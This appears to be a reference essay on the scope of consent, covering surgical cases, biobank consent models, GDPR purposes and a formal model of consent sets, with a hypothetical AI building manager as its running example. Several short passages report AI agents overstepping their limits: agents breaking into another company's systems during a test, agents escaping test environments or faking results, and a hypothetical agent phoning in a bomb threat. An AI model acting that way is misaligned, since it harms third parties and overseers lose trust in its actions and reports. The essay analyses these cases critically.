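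Ana's case is more like the money than the left turns. She named a result, and "working heating" doesn't describe an act that entering her home could be part of. Some entry is a known necessary means, because a technician has to go inside to mend a radiator. Entry in her absence is not necessary if she can be at home before Friday, and it is a shared custom only if she knows that technicians in her building let themselves in. If it is neither necessary nor a shared custom, only *any means* covers Plan 2, and that principle also permits the flatmate to lock up the smoker.

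### Separate rights, and other people's rights

O'Neill gives a general reason why closure fails. Consent is a propositional attitude, she says, so it does not transfer to the logical implications, causal consequences or more specific aspects of what someone consents to. A person who consents to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would imply has not consented to receiving the bad news. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill therefore calls consent "intransitive", meaning that it does not pass along a chain as "taller than" does.

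She concludes that people genuinely consent to rather little, so appeals to consent can justify rather little. If this is a claim about permission, it goes too far, because permission extended even to the Scottish syringe, which the patient had not agreed to. Permission does not cover a step that would breach a further right, because a person makes exceptions to her rights one at a time. Someone who enters Ana's home therefore needs his own exception.

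O'Neill thinks that treating silence as tacit consent threatens to make people consent to everything they fail to protest against. People stay silent because they haven't noticed what is happening, or because they are tired or afraid of what might happen if they object. Ana's silence about the master key is even weaker evidence of consent, because nobody had mentioned the key and she had nothing to object to.

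Ana's consent cannot permit anyone to divert Ben's heat, because she has no power to release anyone from a duty owed to him. A closure principle determines what else a person has consented to, but it cannot give her that power. Plan 3 would wrong Ben even if diverting his heat were the only way to warm Ana's flat and everyone in the building knew it.

Recent writing on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, applies the same limit to delegation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a right to let a machine use one's online accounts, but only within the entitlements one already has. A user who cannot open a file herself does not gain access to it by sending an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) likewise holds that an agent is bound by the limits that apply to the person it acts for. Riedl and Desai mention a hypothetical agent that phones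 in a bomb threat because its user wants to avoid a boring lecture. The user could not have authorised the threat, even though she wanted to miss the lecture.

This suggests a test. If Ana may not turn the valve that leaves Ben cold, she cannot authorise the manager to turn it. An action that passes the test may still be unauthorised. Ana may read her own sensor records, but it does not follow that the manager may read them whenever doing so would serve her goals.

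The landlord owns the pipes, and Ben's lease may let him move heat around the building as long as every flat stays above 18 °C. If so, the manager may be able to divert some of Ben's heat without wronging him, but the permission comes from Ben's lease, not from Ana's request. Otherwise the manager has to ask Ben. Taking heat from Ben's flat is also the means of warming Ana's, not just a side effect of the plan.

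### The wrong ear and the unexpected cysts

Surgeons often discover something new after the patient has agreed to an operation and can no longer answer questions. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a woman consulted an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a perforated eardrum and a polyp, and advised her to have the polyp and some small bones that were probably diseased removed. She talked to her family doctor and agreed. The specialist had not been able to examine her left ear properly until she was under anaesthetic. He then found that it was in a worse state than the right, and operated on it instead.

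She sued for assault and battery, claiming that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing. A jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that order, but also rejected the surgeon's argument that he should win outright. The court said that a patient who weighs the risks of a particular operation and agrees to it authorises her doctor to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The surgeon's skill and lack of bad intent were not a defence, but a jury could consider his good faith and the benefits of the operation when setting the damages.

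The surgeon also argued that the family doctor, who was in the room and did not object, had consented on her behalf. The court noted that she had asked the doctor to come because she was nervous, and that nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation. But it left a jury to decide whether she had consented, and in its second opinion in *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), the Minnesota Supreme Court repeated that the evidence had not conclusively shown consent, express or implied.

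If the woman's goal was to hear better, surgery on either ear was a means to it, so *any means* would have permitted what the surgeon did. A defender of that principle could say that her goal was only to cure her right ear. But then what the principle permits depends on how narrowly we describe the goal, and a surgeon will often describe it more broadly than his patient would.

*Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956) seems to point the other way. A woman in North Carolina agreed to have her appendix removed. During the operation, the surgeon found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis (inflammation of a vein) in her leg, and said the surgeon had told her he caused it by cutting a blood vessel. Five doctors testified that this could not be the cause. The trial judge dismissed her claim without letting a jury decide it, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the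 dismissal.

The court held that when a patient agrees to a major internal operation, courts should treat her consent as general unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may then deal with any abnormal or diseased condition in the area of the original incision if his sound professional judgment requires it. This rule applies only if the patient cannot consent at the time and nobody authorized to consent for her is immediately available.

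The court preferred this to the older rule because judges had formed that rule when surgeons operated in the patient's home, usually on a patient who was awake and could be asked. Anaesthesia made asking impossible and meant that surgeons often could not complete a diagnosis until they had made the incision. The cysts were slightly less than an inch across, but such a cyst can grow to hold several quarts of liquid. The court asked whether the surgeon should have taken off his gown and gone to find someone who could agree, or closed the wound and told the patient about the danger after she woke up.

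For support it quoted *Bennan v. Parsonnet*, a 1912 New Jersey case in which a surgeon operated on a more serious rupture than the one he had planned to repair. The judges reasoned that an unconscious patient needs someone to act for him, and that the law should give this role to the surgeon he chose. This reasoning differs from a closure principle, under which the patient's agreement to the goal would itself permit the further step. Here the surgeon permits it on the patient's behalf, because the patient can't.

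*Kennedy* still seems too generous to surgeons in one respect. The doctors testified that puncturing such cysts was accepted practice, but the patient may not have known that. The court's wording, "any abnormal or diseased condition", could also cover removing an ovary, which would matter far more to many patients. The patient could have ruled out such procedures in advance, but only if she had thought of them. The surgeon knew what he might find and could have asked her before the anaesthetic what to do about it.

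*Mohr* and *Kennedy* are more alike than they look. The court in *Mohr* also accepted that a surgeon may extend an operation if he discovers, during it, a condition that would endanger the patient's life or health. But the specialist in *Mohr* found the diseased left ear in a separate examination, after he had decided that the operation the patient had agreed to was unnecessary. In *Kennedy*, the cysts were near an incision that the surgeon had permission to make. In the Florida case *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, the court considered a patient who agrees to an operation because of a mistaken diagnosis that it will be simple and safe. If doctors learn, while the patient is still conscious, that the operation is difficult and dangerous, and there is no emergency, the earlier consent is not enough.

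So *Kennedy* depends heavily on the surgeon being unable to ask the patient. Suppose a technician is mending Ana's radiator at a time she agreed to, and notices a loose valve an inch away. He can probably tighten it, just as the surgeon could puncture the cysts. But *Kennedy* does not support using the master key, because Ana is awake and can be asked by phone.

### Unforeseen means

A human caretaker who hears "get my heating working" will think of a few familiar methods, such as ringing a technician, bleeding the radiators or bringing up an electric heater. Tenants know roughly what caretakers do and have had years to complain about any of these methods they disliked. Shared custom therefore limits what he is likely to try, even if neither he nor the tenant thinks about consent.

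An AI planner may consider far more methods. Suppose the manager compares 10,000 ways of warming Ana's flat, of which 50 are customary, and picks the cheapest. If customary methods were no cheaper or dearer than others on average, and their costs varied just as much, the probability that it would pick one of them would be

*50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%.*

The real figure would be higher, because people tend to keep using methods that work well. But as the planner considers a larger number of unfamiliar methods, one of them becomes more likely to work better than all the familiar ones.

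Some methods are also cheap *because* they breach a right. Plan 2 saves the landlord money because the technician doesn't have to fit in with Ana's working day. Plan 3 needs no new parts because Ben supplies the heat without being paid. A planner that counts only the landlord's costs will therefore tend to favour steps that need somebody's consent, unless its instructions exclude them.

Custom doesn't cover such methods, and the lack of a rule against them is not permission. Nobody has told landlords not to use a year of sensor records to divert heat from one tenant to another, because until recently no caretaker could have done it. Manson suggests that people should tell others about any departure from the background they share. He applies this principle to the customer who wants unusually small apples and to the patient with a phobia of Scottish things, who are both asking for something.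 It seems fair to apply it to the consent-receiver as well. If Ana has to mention an unusual restriction, the manager should have to mention an unusual method, especially since only the manager knows about it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examines an incident in which agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's approval of the test could not have permitted the break-in, because only Hugging Face could authorize access to its systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

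Most unforeseen means are less dramatic. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" or to summarise a report and send it. Each instruction gives a goal but does not specify which files the agent may open, who may receive the report or how long the permission lasts. The agent has to infer a series of operations, most of which the user has neither clearly authorised nor clearly forbidden.

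### Is delegation still worth it?

If agreeing to a goal permits so little, delegation may seem pointless. Ana asked for help because she did not want to organise the repair herself. Suppose Plan 1 has 200 steps, such as checking calendars and ordering a valve, and the manager asks her about each one. If each answer takes half a minute, she will spend 100 minutes on a repair she could have arranged with one phone call. The court in *Kennedy* had a similar worry about surgery, and quoted a mocking description, from an earlier judgment, of an operation following "plans and specifications approved in advance by the patient".

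Users already complain about how AI agents carry out tasks. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one. The paper also paraphrases a Reddit user who supervises most of what an agent does and says this takes several times longer than doing the task alone.

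But the same research also shows why people can't simply leave agents to act unsupervised. Mittal and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pochampally and others, in which users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the result a success. This suggests that users care about more than the result, though it does not prove that the agents acted outside the scope of consent, since people also regret things they did permit. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought that the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If they are right, an agent cannot safely act first and wait for complaints.

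The objection is strong against a rule that requires consent for every step, but nothing so far supports that rule. Almost none of the 200 steps in Plan 1 would breach Ana's rights. The landlord may check his technician's calendar and buy a valve without asking her. She has to agree to the visit, and the plan already has her confirm a time for it. In Plan 2, she must also answer one more question, about the key. Plan 3 is slower because it needs her agreement about the sensor records and Ben's about the heat, but the delay does not remove Ben's right to be asked.

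People can also approve a rule that covers many steps. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way, and proposes a *delegation envelope*, a set of actions that an agent may take without asking. The agent must ask if an action is at the boundary, and must stop or refer the matter to someone else if the action is outside it. For example, an agent may draft a message but not send it, or hold an air fare but not buy the ticket. The paper also describes a version for uncertain cases, in which the agent needs more confidence that an action is authorised if the action is more serious.

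An envelope still needs interpretation. Someone has to write its rules in ordinary language, and a planner that searches widely may find an action that fits the wording but that the author never imagined. The author doesn't have to foresee every such action if the agent treats doubtful ones as lying at the envelope's boundary. For example, Ana might say that technicians may enter only at times she confirms, and that the manager must ask about anything else that involves her home or her data. That one sentence covers the sensor records even if she doesn't know they exist.

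She could also approve several means before anyone chooses between them, as Aquinas describes. If the manager sends her the two plans that do not involve Ben, she can reply that either is fine. The manager may then use the master key on Thursday, if that suits the technician better, without asking her again.

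## Consent to policies and standing permissions

Suppose Ana had answered the manager with a rule instead of a result: "Repair by appointment. If none is possible by Thursday noon, ask me. If a pipe bursts, come in." She is consenting to a policy, which covers situations that have not arisen and may never arise, such as a burst pipe or a technician who isn't free by Thursday noon. If she wants the last part to apply for as long as she lives there, it is also a *standing permission*, which stays in force and applies whenever its condition holds.

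Standing permissions are common. A parent may tell a school nurse to give her son an antihistamine if a wasp stings him, and a householder may leave a key next door in case of fire. They are most useful when the person giving permission can't be asked at the time, as with a patient under anaesthetic.

### What a rule adds to a list or a result

Ana's rule allows entry at a time she has confirmed, or without an appointment if a pipe bursts. A list of permitted acts would include entry without an appointment but leave out the condition, so the manager could send someone in unannounced on any day.

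We could put the condition into the description of the act, so that the list contains "entering because a pipe has burst". This works for simple conditions, but limits on combinations of acts are harder to list. Suppose Ana works nights and will give up one morning's sleep for the repair, but not two. She would accept a visit on Tuesday or a visit on Thursday, so both belong on the list, but the list then permits both visits. Whether the technician may come on Thursday depends on whether he came on Tuesday. We could include that in the description too, as "visiting on Thursday, not having visited on Tuesday", but then we have only rewritten the rule as a list of long descriptions.

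If there is no appointment by Thursday noon, the manager must ask Ana. The manager doesn't need her consent to ask a question, but this fallback matters because Ana withholds consent for anyone to come in until she answers, unless a pipe bursts. If the technician has no free appointment, Ana therefore decides whether to accept a missed deadline or allow the manager to use the master key. Her original request for a warm flat by Friday evening had no fallback, so the manager would have had to make that choice.

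As consent, the rule only determines which acts would not wrong her, even though it sounds like a set of orders. If a pipe bursts and the manager can shut off the water from the basement, it may do that instead of opening her door.

### Blood for studies nobody has designed

A *biobank* stores blood, tissue and health data from many donors so that researchers can use them for years. *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* explains that the people who set one up often can't say which studies it will support, because new ideas and techniques keep appearing. Donors therefore have to agree to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

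Research on stored blood carries no direct risk to the donor's health, but Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, note that someone might still identify her by linking her health data to other data about her. A donor might therefore let one laboratory have her genetic data and another her medical history, but not let anyone combine the two. This is a limit on a combination, like Ana's limit of one morning's sleep.

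Biobanks use several models of consent, which differ in what the donor agrees to and when the biobank has to ask her again. *Recommendations for the development of Egyptian human biobanking ethical guidelines* defines most of them.

| Model | What the donor agrees to | When the biobank asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One study with a stated aim | Before every new study |
| Broad consent | Future studies of certain kinds, with stated restrictions | When a study falls outside those kinds or restrictions |
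| Blanket consent | Any use | Never |
| Tiered consent | The categories of research she selects | When a study falls outside those categories |
| Dynamic consent | Joining the biobank, and then each study she accepts online | Before every new study |

"Dynamic consent" has more than one meaning. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a personalised digital interface that connects researchers with participants. A biobank could use such an interface with broad consent too. The table follows Bruns and Winkler, who use the term only for a model in which the donor decides about each study. They also discuss *meta consent*, in which donors choose how and when researchers will ask for their consent. For example, a donor might give broad consent to cancer research but want to decide about each genetic study separately.

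Broad consent is consent to a policy. The donor in effect allows their sample to be used in any study of a certain kind that the ethics committee approves, provided that researchers ask about any other use and stop if the donor withdraws. Hofmann, in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, lists safe handling of information and the right to withdraw among the usual conditions for allowing broad consent. UK Biobank has used it successfully, according to *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*. Blanket consent has less support. *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking* reports that Dutch ethics boards generally reject it and require biobanks to limit consent to a particular area of research.

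### Whether broad consent is informed enough

In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson applies his point about the borrowed car to biobanks. All consent is broad but has boundaries, so a donor who agrees to unspecified studies has not agreed to let the biobank sell her data or pass it to an insurer.

But Manson adds that medical ethics requires *informed* consent, which also involves standards for how people should decide and how much researchers must tell them first. A donor's permission might therefore have clear boundaries and still fall short of informed consent.

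Critics of broad consent say that a donor who knows only what kind of research to expect is not well enough informed. Bruns and Winkler reply that if this were true, biobanks would have to turn away people who want to give broad consent, because insufficiently informed consent is invalid. They cite a survey in which most of the German cancer patients preferred broad consent to consent for each study. They also point out that a biobank could tell donors about each study without asking their permission for it, and leave them free to withdraw.

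This is a good answer to the demand for information. Bruns and Winkler are less convincing about control. They imagine Melvin, who accepts one study of his genetic data and rejects another. He may have decided on a whim, or out of an unconscious bias against the woman who leads the second study. They say respect for autonomy does not require anyone to act on such choices, and they object that dynamic consent treats these choices like any others.

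But Melvin doesn't need a good reason to keep his right. If people can consent on a whim, they can also refuse on one. A better defence of broad consent is that a biobank need not offer donors every choice they would like. A clinician can decline to take blood from a patient who refuses Scottish syringes, and a biobank can likewise decline samples from people who want to choose each study.

### When to ask donors again

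Someone has to decide when a study falls outside broad consent. On one view, donors consent to a framework, which includes the biobank's aims, its conditions for using samples and how it oversees research. The biobank may approve new studies within the framework, but it must ask donors again if the framework changes fundamentally. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* gives two core conditions for broad consent to stay in force: an administrative framework for the collection remains in place, and new research does not change the overall aims or governance.

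These conditions leave some hard cases. Suppose a woman gave blood for research on heart disease when researchers could test only a few genes. They now want to sequence her whole genome and let a drug company use the results, still for research on heart disease. The change in method matters because her whole genome may reveal illnesses she did not expect to learn about and could make her easier to identify. A method's newness alone does not matter, any more than the origin of a syringe does. The drug company is a clearer case because consent permits particular agents to act. If her form mentioned only hospitals and universities, the biobank has to ask her before a company uses her data.

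*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* raises the question of who should decide whether a new use is different enough to need fresh consent. Researchers have an obvious interest in finding that fresh consent isn't needed. According to *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen*, research often develops gradually, with no clear point at which a new project begins, so a biobank needs an independent ethics board whichever model it uses.

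The wording of the original consent can also prove inadequate. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) describes LifeGene, a Swedish biobank that had already recruited many donors when the national data regulator temporarily suspended it. The regulator thought the broad consent did not describe the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming rules.

Asking about everything would avoid these problems but create another. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns of "consent fatigue" and argues that routine consent loses what makes it valid. Someone who clicks "accept" on her fortieth request without reading it has hardly considered the study.

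### What donors choose

Studies conflict on which form of consent people prefer. In Latvia in 2019, 62% of respondents preferred specific consent and 27% preferred broad consent, according to *Awareness, Attitudes and Willingness to Donate Biological Samples to a Biobank*. In *When Biobanks Meet Religion*, between 50% and 58% of Polish medical students wanted specific consent, depending on how religious they were, and only about one in ten wanted broad consent. But in Malawi and South Africa, 23 of the 34 people who gave individual interviews for *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* preferred broad or tiered consent to specific consent.

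People's survey answers may differ from the choices they would make as donors. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports real choices by 18,212 people in an Australian project that screened couples for genetic conditions they might pass on to their children. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future uses of their samples and data. Only 23.5% did so, and the rest gave broad consent.

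The 76.5% figure is probably due more to the design of the website than to a preference for broad consent. Most participants enrolled through a website where the questions were on an optional page, and 91% of the website users who made no selections never opened that page. When the page was a normal step in enrolment, 75 of 86 people answered, and so did all 132 people in a pilot group who had help from staff.

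Of those who answered, 78% would share their samples and data with universities, but only 34% would share them with commercial organisations. Broad consent that included companies would therefore have gone further than most of them wanted. Weak evidence from a small pilot group suggests that the people who chose to open the page were not unusually restrictive compared with those who never saw the questions. Everyone in the pilot group answered, and 69% of their answers were "yes", compared with 66% overall.

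### Consent to purposes

European data protection law makes purposes part of what people consent to. Under Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent can make it lawful to use someone's personal data for "one or more specific purposes". Consent is one of several legal grounds, but an organisation that relies on it has to say what the data are for.

Taken strictly, this would make broad consent very difficult. *Sharing and Reuse of Sensitive Data and Samples*, which predates the GDPR, said that truly informed consent should name a specific research purpose and cover a single study. The GDPR allows broader consent. Recital 33, a passage in its preamble that guides interpretation, recognises that researchers often cannot fully identify their purpose when they collect data. It says people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" that meet recognised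 ethical standards. An area such as heart disease is broader than one study but much narrower than research in general.

Donors care about purposes too. Haas and colleagues found that 82% of those who answered would share their samples and data for health research, but only 68% for research on populations and ancestry. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025) reports that 68% of survey respondents would donate cells to develop treatments for brain diseases, but only 42% to improve basic understanding of the brain. Seventy-eight respondents first said they were unwilling to donate at all, but when shown a list of purposes, only 34 people rejected every one.

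The same physical act can serve different purposes. A laboratory sequences a donor's genome in the same way whether the results are for a cancer study or an insurer. Ana might let the manager read the sensor under her sink to detect leaks, but not to find out whether she has a lodger. A consent set that described only the physical act would either permit both readings or forbid both. The limit on purpose also has to apply after the reading, because the manager could collect the data to look for leaks and use them for something else a year later. So consent to a purpose is partly consent to a policy about what happens after the act.

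### Harm in one branch of a rule

Someone can accept a rule that is good for her overall and still suffer badly in one of the situations it covers. Suppose Ana agrees that if a pipe bursts, the manager may cut the power to her flat before the technician goes in, so that he isn't electrocuted. One night a pipe bursts, the manager cuts the power, and the machine that helps Ana breathe in her sleep stops working. She survives, but with lasting damage to her health. She can truthfully say that she would never have agreed to what happened that night.

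If Ana knew when she agreed that the power cut could stop her machine, and accepted that danger, the harm does not cancel her consent, just as a bad result does not cancel consent to a single act.

But Ana's consent does not release the landlord from every other duty. Just as Healey's surgeon still had to choose the better procedure, the manager still has to take care. If it can tell that a medical device is running in her flat, it should ring her before cutting the power, or shut off the water first and wait. Her rule permits it to cut the power but does not require it to. So the landlord may have wronged Ana by the way his manager used the rule, even though the rule may have been reasonable.

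### The canyon swing

In a video that went viral in 2013, a woman named Jessica stands on the edge of a cliff at a canyon swing, about to drop a hundred metres on a rope. She is terrified, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, that she doesn't want him to push her. He promises not to, then pushes her and laughs. In a later interview, Jessica explained that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that afterwards she was glad he had. She had agreed in advance to a rule for the situation in which she would refuse.

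*Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun 2025) argues that Clayton wronged her, because she withdrew her consent on the cliff. Sun contrasts this with Dougherty's view in *Fickle Consent* (2014) that a present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but not if the person is irrational or otherwise "out of her mind". In Dougherty's example, a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, finds the pain and fear unbearable, and asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks it plausible that the surgeon may carry on.

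Sun replies with the case of a woman who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then finds she is too afraid to go through with it. If her partner continues, he rapes her, no matter how badly fear has impaired her judgement. Fear and pain are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent, and people who are calm tend to underestimate them.

Someone who tries on a dress today may know everything about it and still be in no position to promise to wear it, unaltered, in a year, because she may change. In the same way, Jessica could learn all about canyon swings without knowing how she would feel on the edge. Even so, Sun thinks Jessica's consent was valid until she revoked it.

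Sun argues that consent protects *bodily integrity* as well as autonomy. By this she means the body as the place where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. Even someone who can't make autonomous choices experiences what others do to her body, and Sun thinks that nobody has the authority to stop her later self from protecting it. This explains why it would be wrong to withhold life-saving treatment from a woman with dementia who now wants it, even if she refused it in advance when she was well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that a "no" to a bodily intervention often counts even if the person could not have given an autonomous "yes".

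Sun's view is easy to accept in Jessica's case, because staying on the cliff would have done her no harm, but harder to accept when a surgeon is halfway through an operation and the patient will die if he stops. Sun accepts, though, that acting without consent is sometimes justified overall. She describes a woman who asks her family to commit her to hospital if she ever becomes suicidal. When the time comes, the woman begs them not to. Sun thinks that they should commit her anyway, but that doing so infringes her bodily integrity and gives them reason to feel guilty.

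On Sun's view, the family has to justify its action by the danger to the woman, not by her earlier consent. This is better than saying that her refusal does not count, because then anyone who wanted to continue would only have to decide that the other person was out of her mind.

### Being glad afterwards

Jessica's gladness is not enough to help Clayton, even on an account that allows consent after an act. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that such consent can work in the same way as consent beforehand. On his account, the person must not mind the act, in the sense that she gives up any claim to compensation, and she can do this before or after it. He distinguishes this attitude from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river and a poisonous scorpion had crawled inside, the owner may be glad and still demand payment for the bag.

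Sun thinks that even if someone doesn't mind what was done to them, it doesn't follow that they consented to it. She imagines a surgeon who is very good at predicting which patients will like the results of cosmetic surgery. While repairing a man's broken nose, he also does cosmetic work that the man has refused. The man wakes up, loves his new nose and does not press charges, but the surgeon has still wronged him. The man can decide afterwards what the surgeon owes him, but that doesn't mean he had permitted the cosmetic work.

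The case matters for automated planners because they may become good at such predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that algorithms might reliably predict which refused treatments patients would be glad to have had. If Sun is right about the nose, a correct prediction that Ana will be pleased with a repair does not permit the manager to make it after she has refused.

### Withdrawing consent

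Sun limits her argument to the body, and suggests that consent about property is sometimes irrevocable, as when someone gives a present. But giving a present transfers ownership, so the giver has no right left to reassert. Ana keeps her right over her flat when she lets someone in, and can normally tell him to leave. If a pipe bursts on Thursday and she says, "Don't come in", her earlier rule no longer permits entry. Only the danger, such as water pouring through Ben's ceiling, could then justify sending someone in.

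A right to withdraw also limits the power a standing permission gives the other party. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people may have a right to leave a research study at any point because, without it, researchers would have arbitrary control even over participants who had joined freely.

Withdrawing consent affects only what happens next. A donor who leaves a biobank can stop it from using her sample in new studies, but she cannot undo a study that has already finished. Similarly, under the GDPR, withdrawing consent to the use of personal data does not make earlier uses unlawful. The GDPR also requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give.

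### Rare situations

People may accept a rule without understanding what it would permit in unusual circumstances. Kataoka and colleagues asked 326 people in Japan about *brain organoids*, small pieces of tissue, grown from stem cells, that resemble parts of the human brain. Before the survey, 91% had never heard of them. The survey described an institution whose researchers decide how to use donated cells and might grow brain organoids from them. Only 15% said they would donate to it, 36% said they would not, and 37% said it depended. Someone who gives broad consent to medical research may therefore permit a use that she would have refused.

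Only 12% of the survey's respondents were willing to donate without reservations even when the question assumed that donors would receive a full explanation of the study, though fewer refused outright (24%) than under broad consent. Some of the reluctance was probably about brain organoids themselves, so the survey does not show that broad consent is the main problem.

A donor may also decide to go ahead knowing that she can't foresee everything. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia think that consent remains valid if the person knows that she understands poorly and still prefers to proceed. This is a good reply when nobody could have foreseen the use, but not when the biobank already plans to grow brain organoids and doesn't tell her. She accepted uncertainty about future research, which doesn't cover plans the biobank had already made.

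The same applies to the manager. Suppose a pipe bursts in 1% of flats each year. Ana may dismiss this as too unlikely to matter, but if the years are independent, the probability of at least one burst in ten years is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.*

If the manager asks her for a permission that lasts as long as she lives there, the manager should tell her the chance over many years, not just this winter.

If a rule turns out to permit something Ana dislikes, she can withdraw only if she finds out in time. Of the Australian participants who answered the detailed questions, 57.5% wanted a notification every time someone shared their data. Haas and colleagues also found that people revised their choices when something prompted them. In the week after they received their genetic results, 42 people made 202 changes, and 43 people made 219 changes after an email warned them that the website would soon close.

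Telling someone afterwards is enough if she can still stop what she objects to. If the manager starts reading the sensor under Ana's sink every hour instead of every day, it can tell her afterwards, and she can stop the hourly readings. But she cannot take back a year of records once the manager has sent them to another company. If her rule leaves it unclear whether she has permitted sending them, the manager needs to ask her first.

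## Defining a consent set formally

A planning system has to check a plan against somebody's consent before it acts, so "get my heating working" or "repair by appointment" has to become a test that a program can run. The test depends on whether the consent set contains actions, outcomes or policies. The comparison below and its calculations about Ana's flat are original to this reference, but they use standard notation and some published results.

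### States, actions and policies

The notation comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system interacts with its surroundings to learn which actions bring the highest reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) sets out a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A policy π assigns an action π(*s*) to every state *s*. The full version also has a reward for each step, which we can leave out because consent settles what the manager may do, not what it should aim for.

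The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to record anything from the past that matters. A simple state of Ana's flat might record only the day and the temperature. The manager starts in one state and stops at 18:00 on Friday in an *end state*.

*A* needs to include only the actions that require Ana's consent, plus "do nothing", which the manager may always do. So a consent set that leaves out ordering a valve does not forbid it.

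An *action set* *K* contains permitted state-action pairs. It allows a policy that only ever takes permitted pairs:

*(s, π(s)) ∈ K for every state s that π can reach.*

An *outcome set* *E* contains permitted end states and comes with a stated probability *q*. It allows a policy that is likely enough to finish in one of them:

*Pr(end state ∈ E, given π) ≥ q.*

A *policy set* *F* contains the permitted policies themselves, so it allows π if and only if π ∈ *F*.

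*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a "set of acceptable policies" as any non-empty set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random. The paper uses such a set to describe a task that a designer wants a learning agent to do. Ana's policy set has the same form but a different meaning, because she may permit policies that she doesn't want anyone to follow.

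### What an end state leaves out

If the end state includes only the temperature, Ana's outcome set is {20 °C}, which allows all three of the manager's plans. Because all three end at 20 °C, any set of temperatures would allow either all of them or none.

A more detailed end state could also record whether anyone entered Ana's flat in her absence, whether the manager read her sensor records, and whether the manager took heat from Ben. These three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 versions of a flat at 20 °C. Plan 1 ends in the version where none of these things happened. If Ana permits only that version, her consent set excludes Plans 2 and 3.

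But the manager might then find a fourth plan, to switch on Ana's electric oven by remote control and leave it running until Friday evening. Nobody has entered, read her records or taken Ben's heat, so the end state is again 20 °C with "no" for all three features, and the set allows the plan. Somebody could add a feature for the oven, but only after thinking of this plan, and each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of end states.

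The probability *q* causes a different problem. Suppose a repair by appointment had a 90% chance of warming the flat by Friday, and a repair with the master key had a 98% chance because the technician could come earlier. With *q* = 95%, the outcome set would include the master key repair and exclude the appointment. Lowering *q* to 90% would include both, but no value of *q* includes only the appointment. An outcome set excludes a plan from Ana's consent if it is too likely to fail, although a technician who comes when she told him to does not wrong her by failing to mend a pump.

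### Either, but not both

Ana's limit of one morning's sleep showed that a list of permitted acts handles combinations poorly, and the formal version shows why. Suppose she will accept only one intrusion, so a technician may enter in her absence on day 1 or the manager may read her sensor records on day 2, but not both. The states record only the day and the temperature, and the flat is at 15 °C on both days whatever happens on day 1.

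To allow the entry alone, the action set must contain the pair (day 1 at 15 °C, enter). To allow the reading alone, it must contain (day 2 at 15 °C, read). But a policy that enters on day 1 and reads on day 2 uses only those two pairs, so the set allows that policy too.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Does Ana permit it? | Does the action set allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Technician enters | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
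| Nothing | Manager reads records | Yes | Yes |
| Technician enters | Manager reads records | No | Yes |

Removing either pair would exclude the double intrusion, but it would also exclude a single intrusion that Ana permits. The state on day 2 is the same whether or not the technician came, so the set must either allow the reading in both cases or exclude it in both. If the state also records whether anyone entered on day 1, day 2 has two possible states. The action set can then include the reading only in the state where no one entered, which allows exactly the three combinations that Ana permits.

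Logicians meet the same difficulty in sentences such as "you may enter or read my records". We normally infer that the hearer may do whichever he likes, an inference called *free choice permission*. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) discusses a guarded version, which lets us infer permission for one of the options only if nothing forbids that option. Once the technician has entered, Ana's "not both" forbids him to read the records, so we can no longer infer that he may. A program can apply the guard only if it keeps track of whether he has entered.

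Abel and colleagues prove a closely related result about reward. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, so there are four policies, and three are acceptable. Any reward function that makes those three tie for best makes the fourth tie with them. We can see why from Ana's case if rewards add up. Let entering change the total reward by *x* and reading change it by *y*. For "neither", "entry only" and "reading only" to be equally good, *x* and *y* must both be 0, so "both" has the same total as the others.

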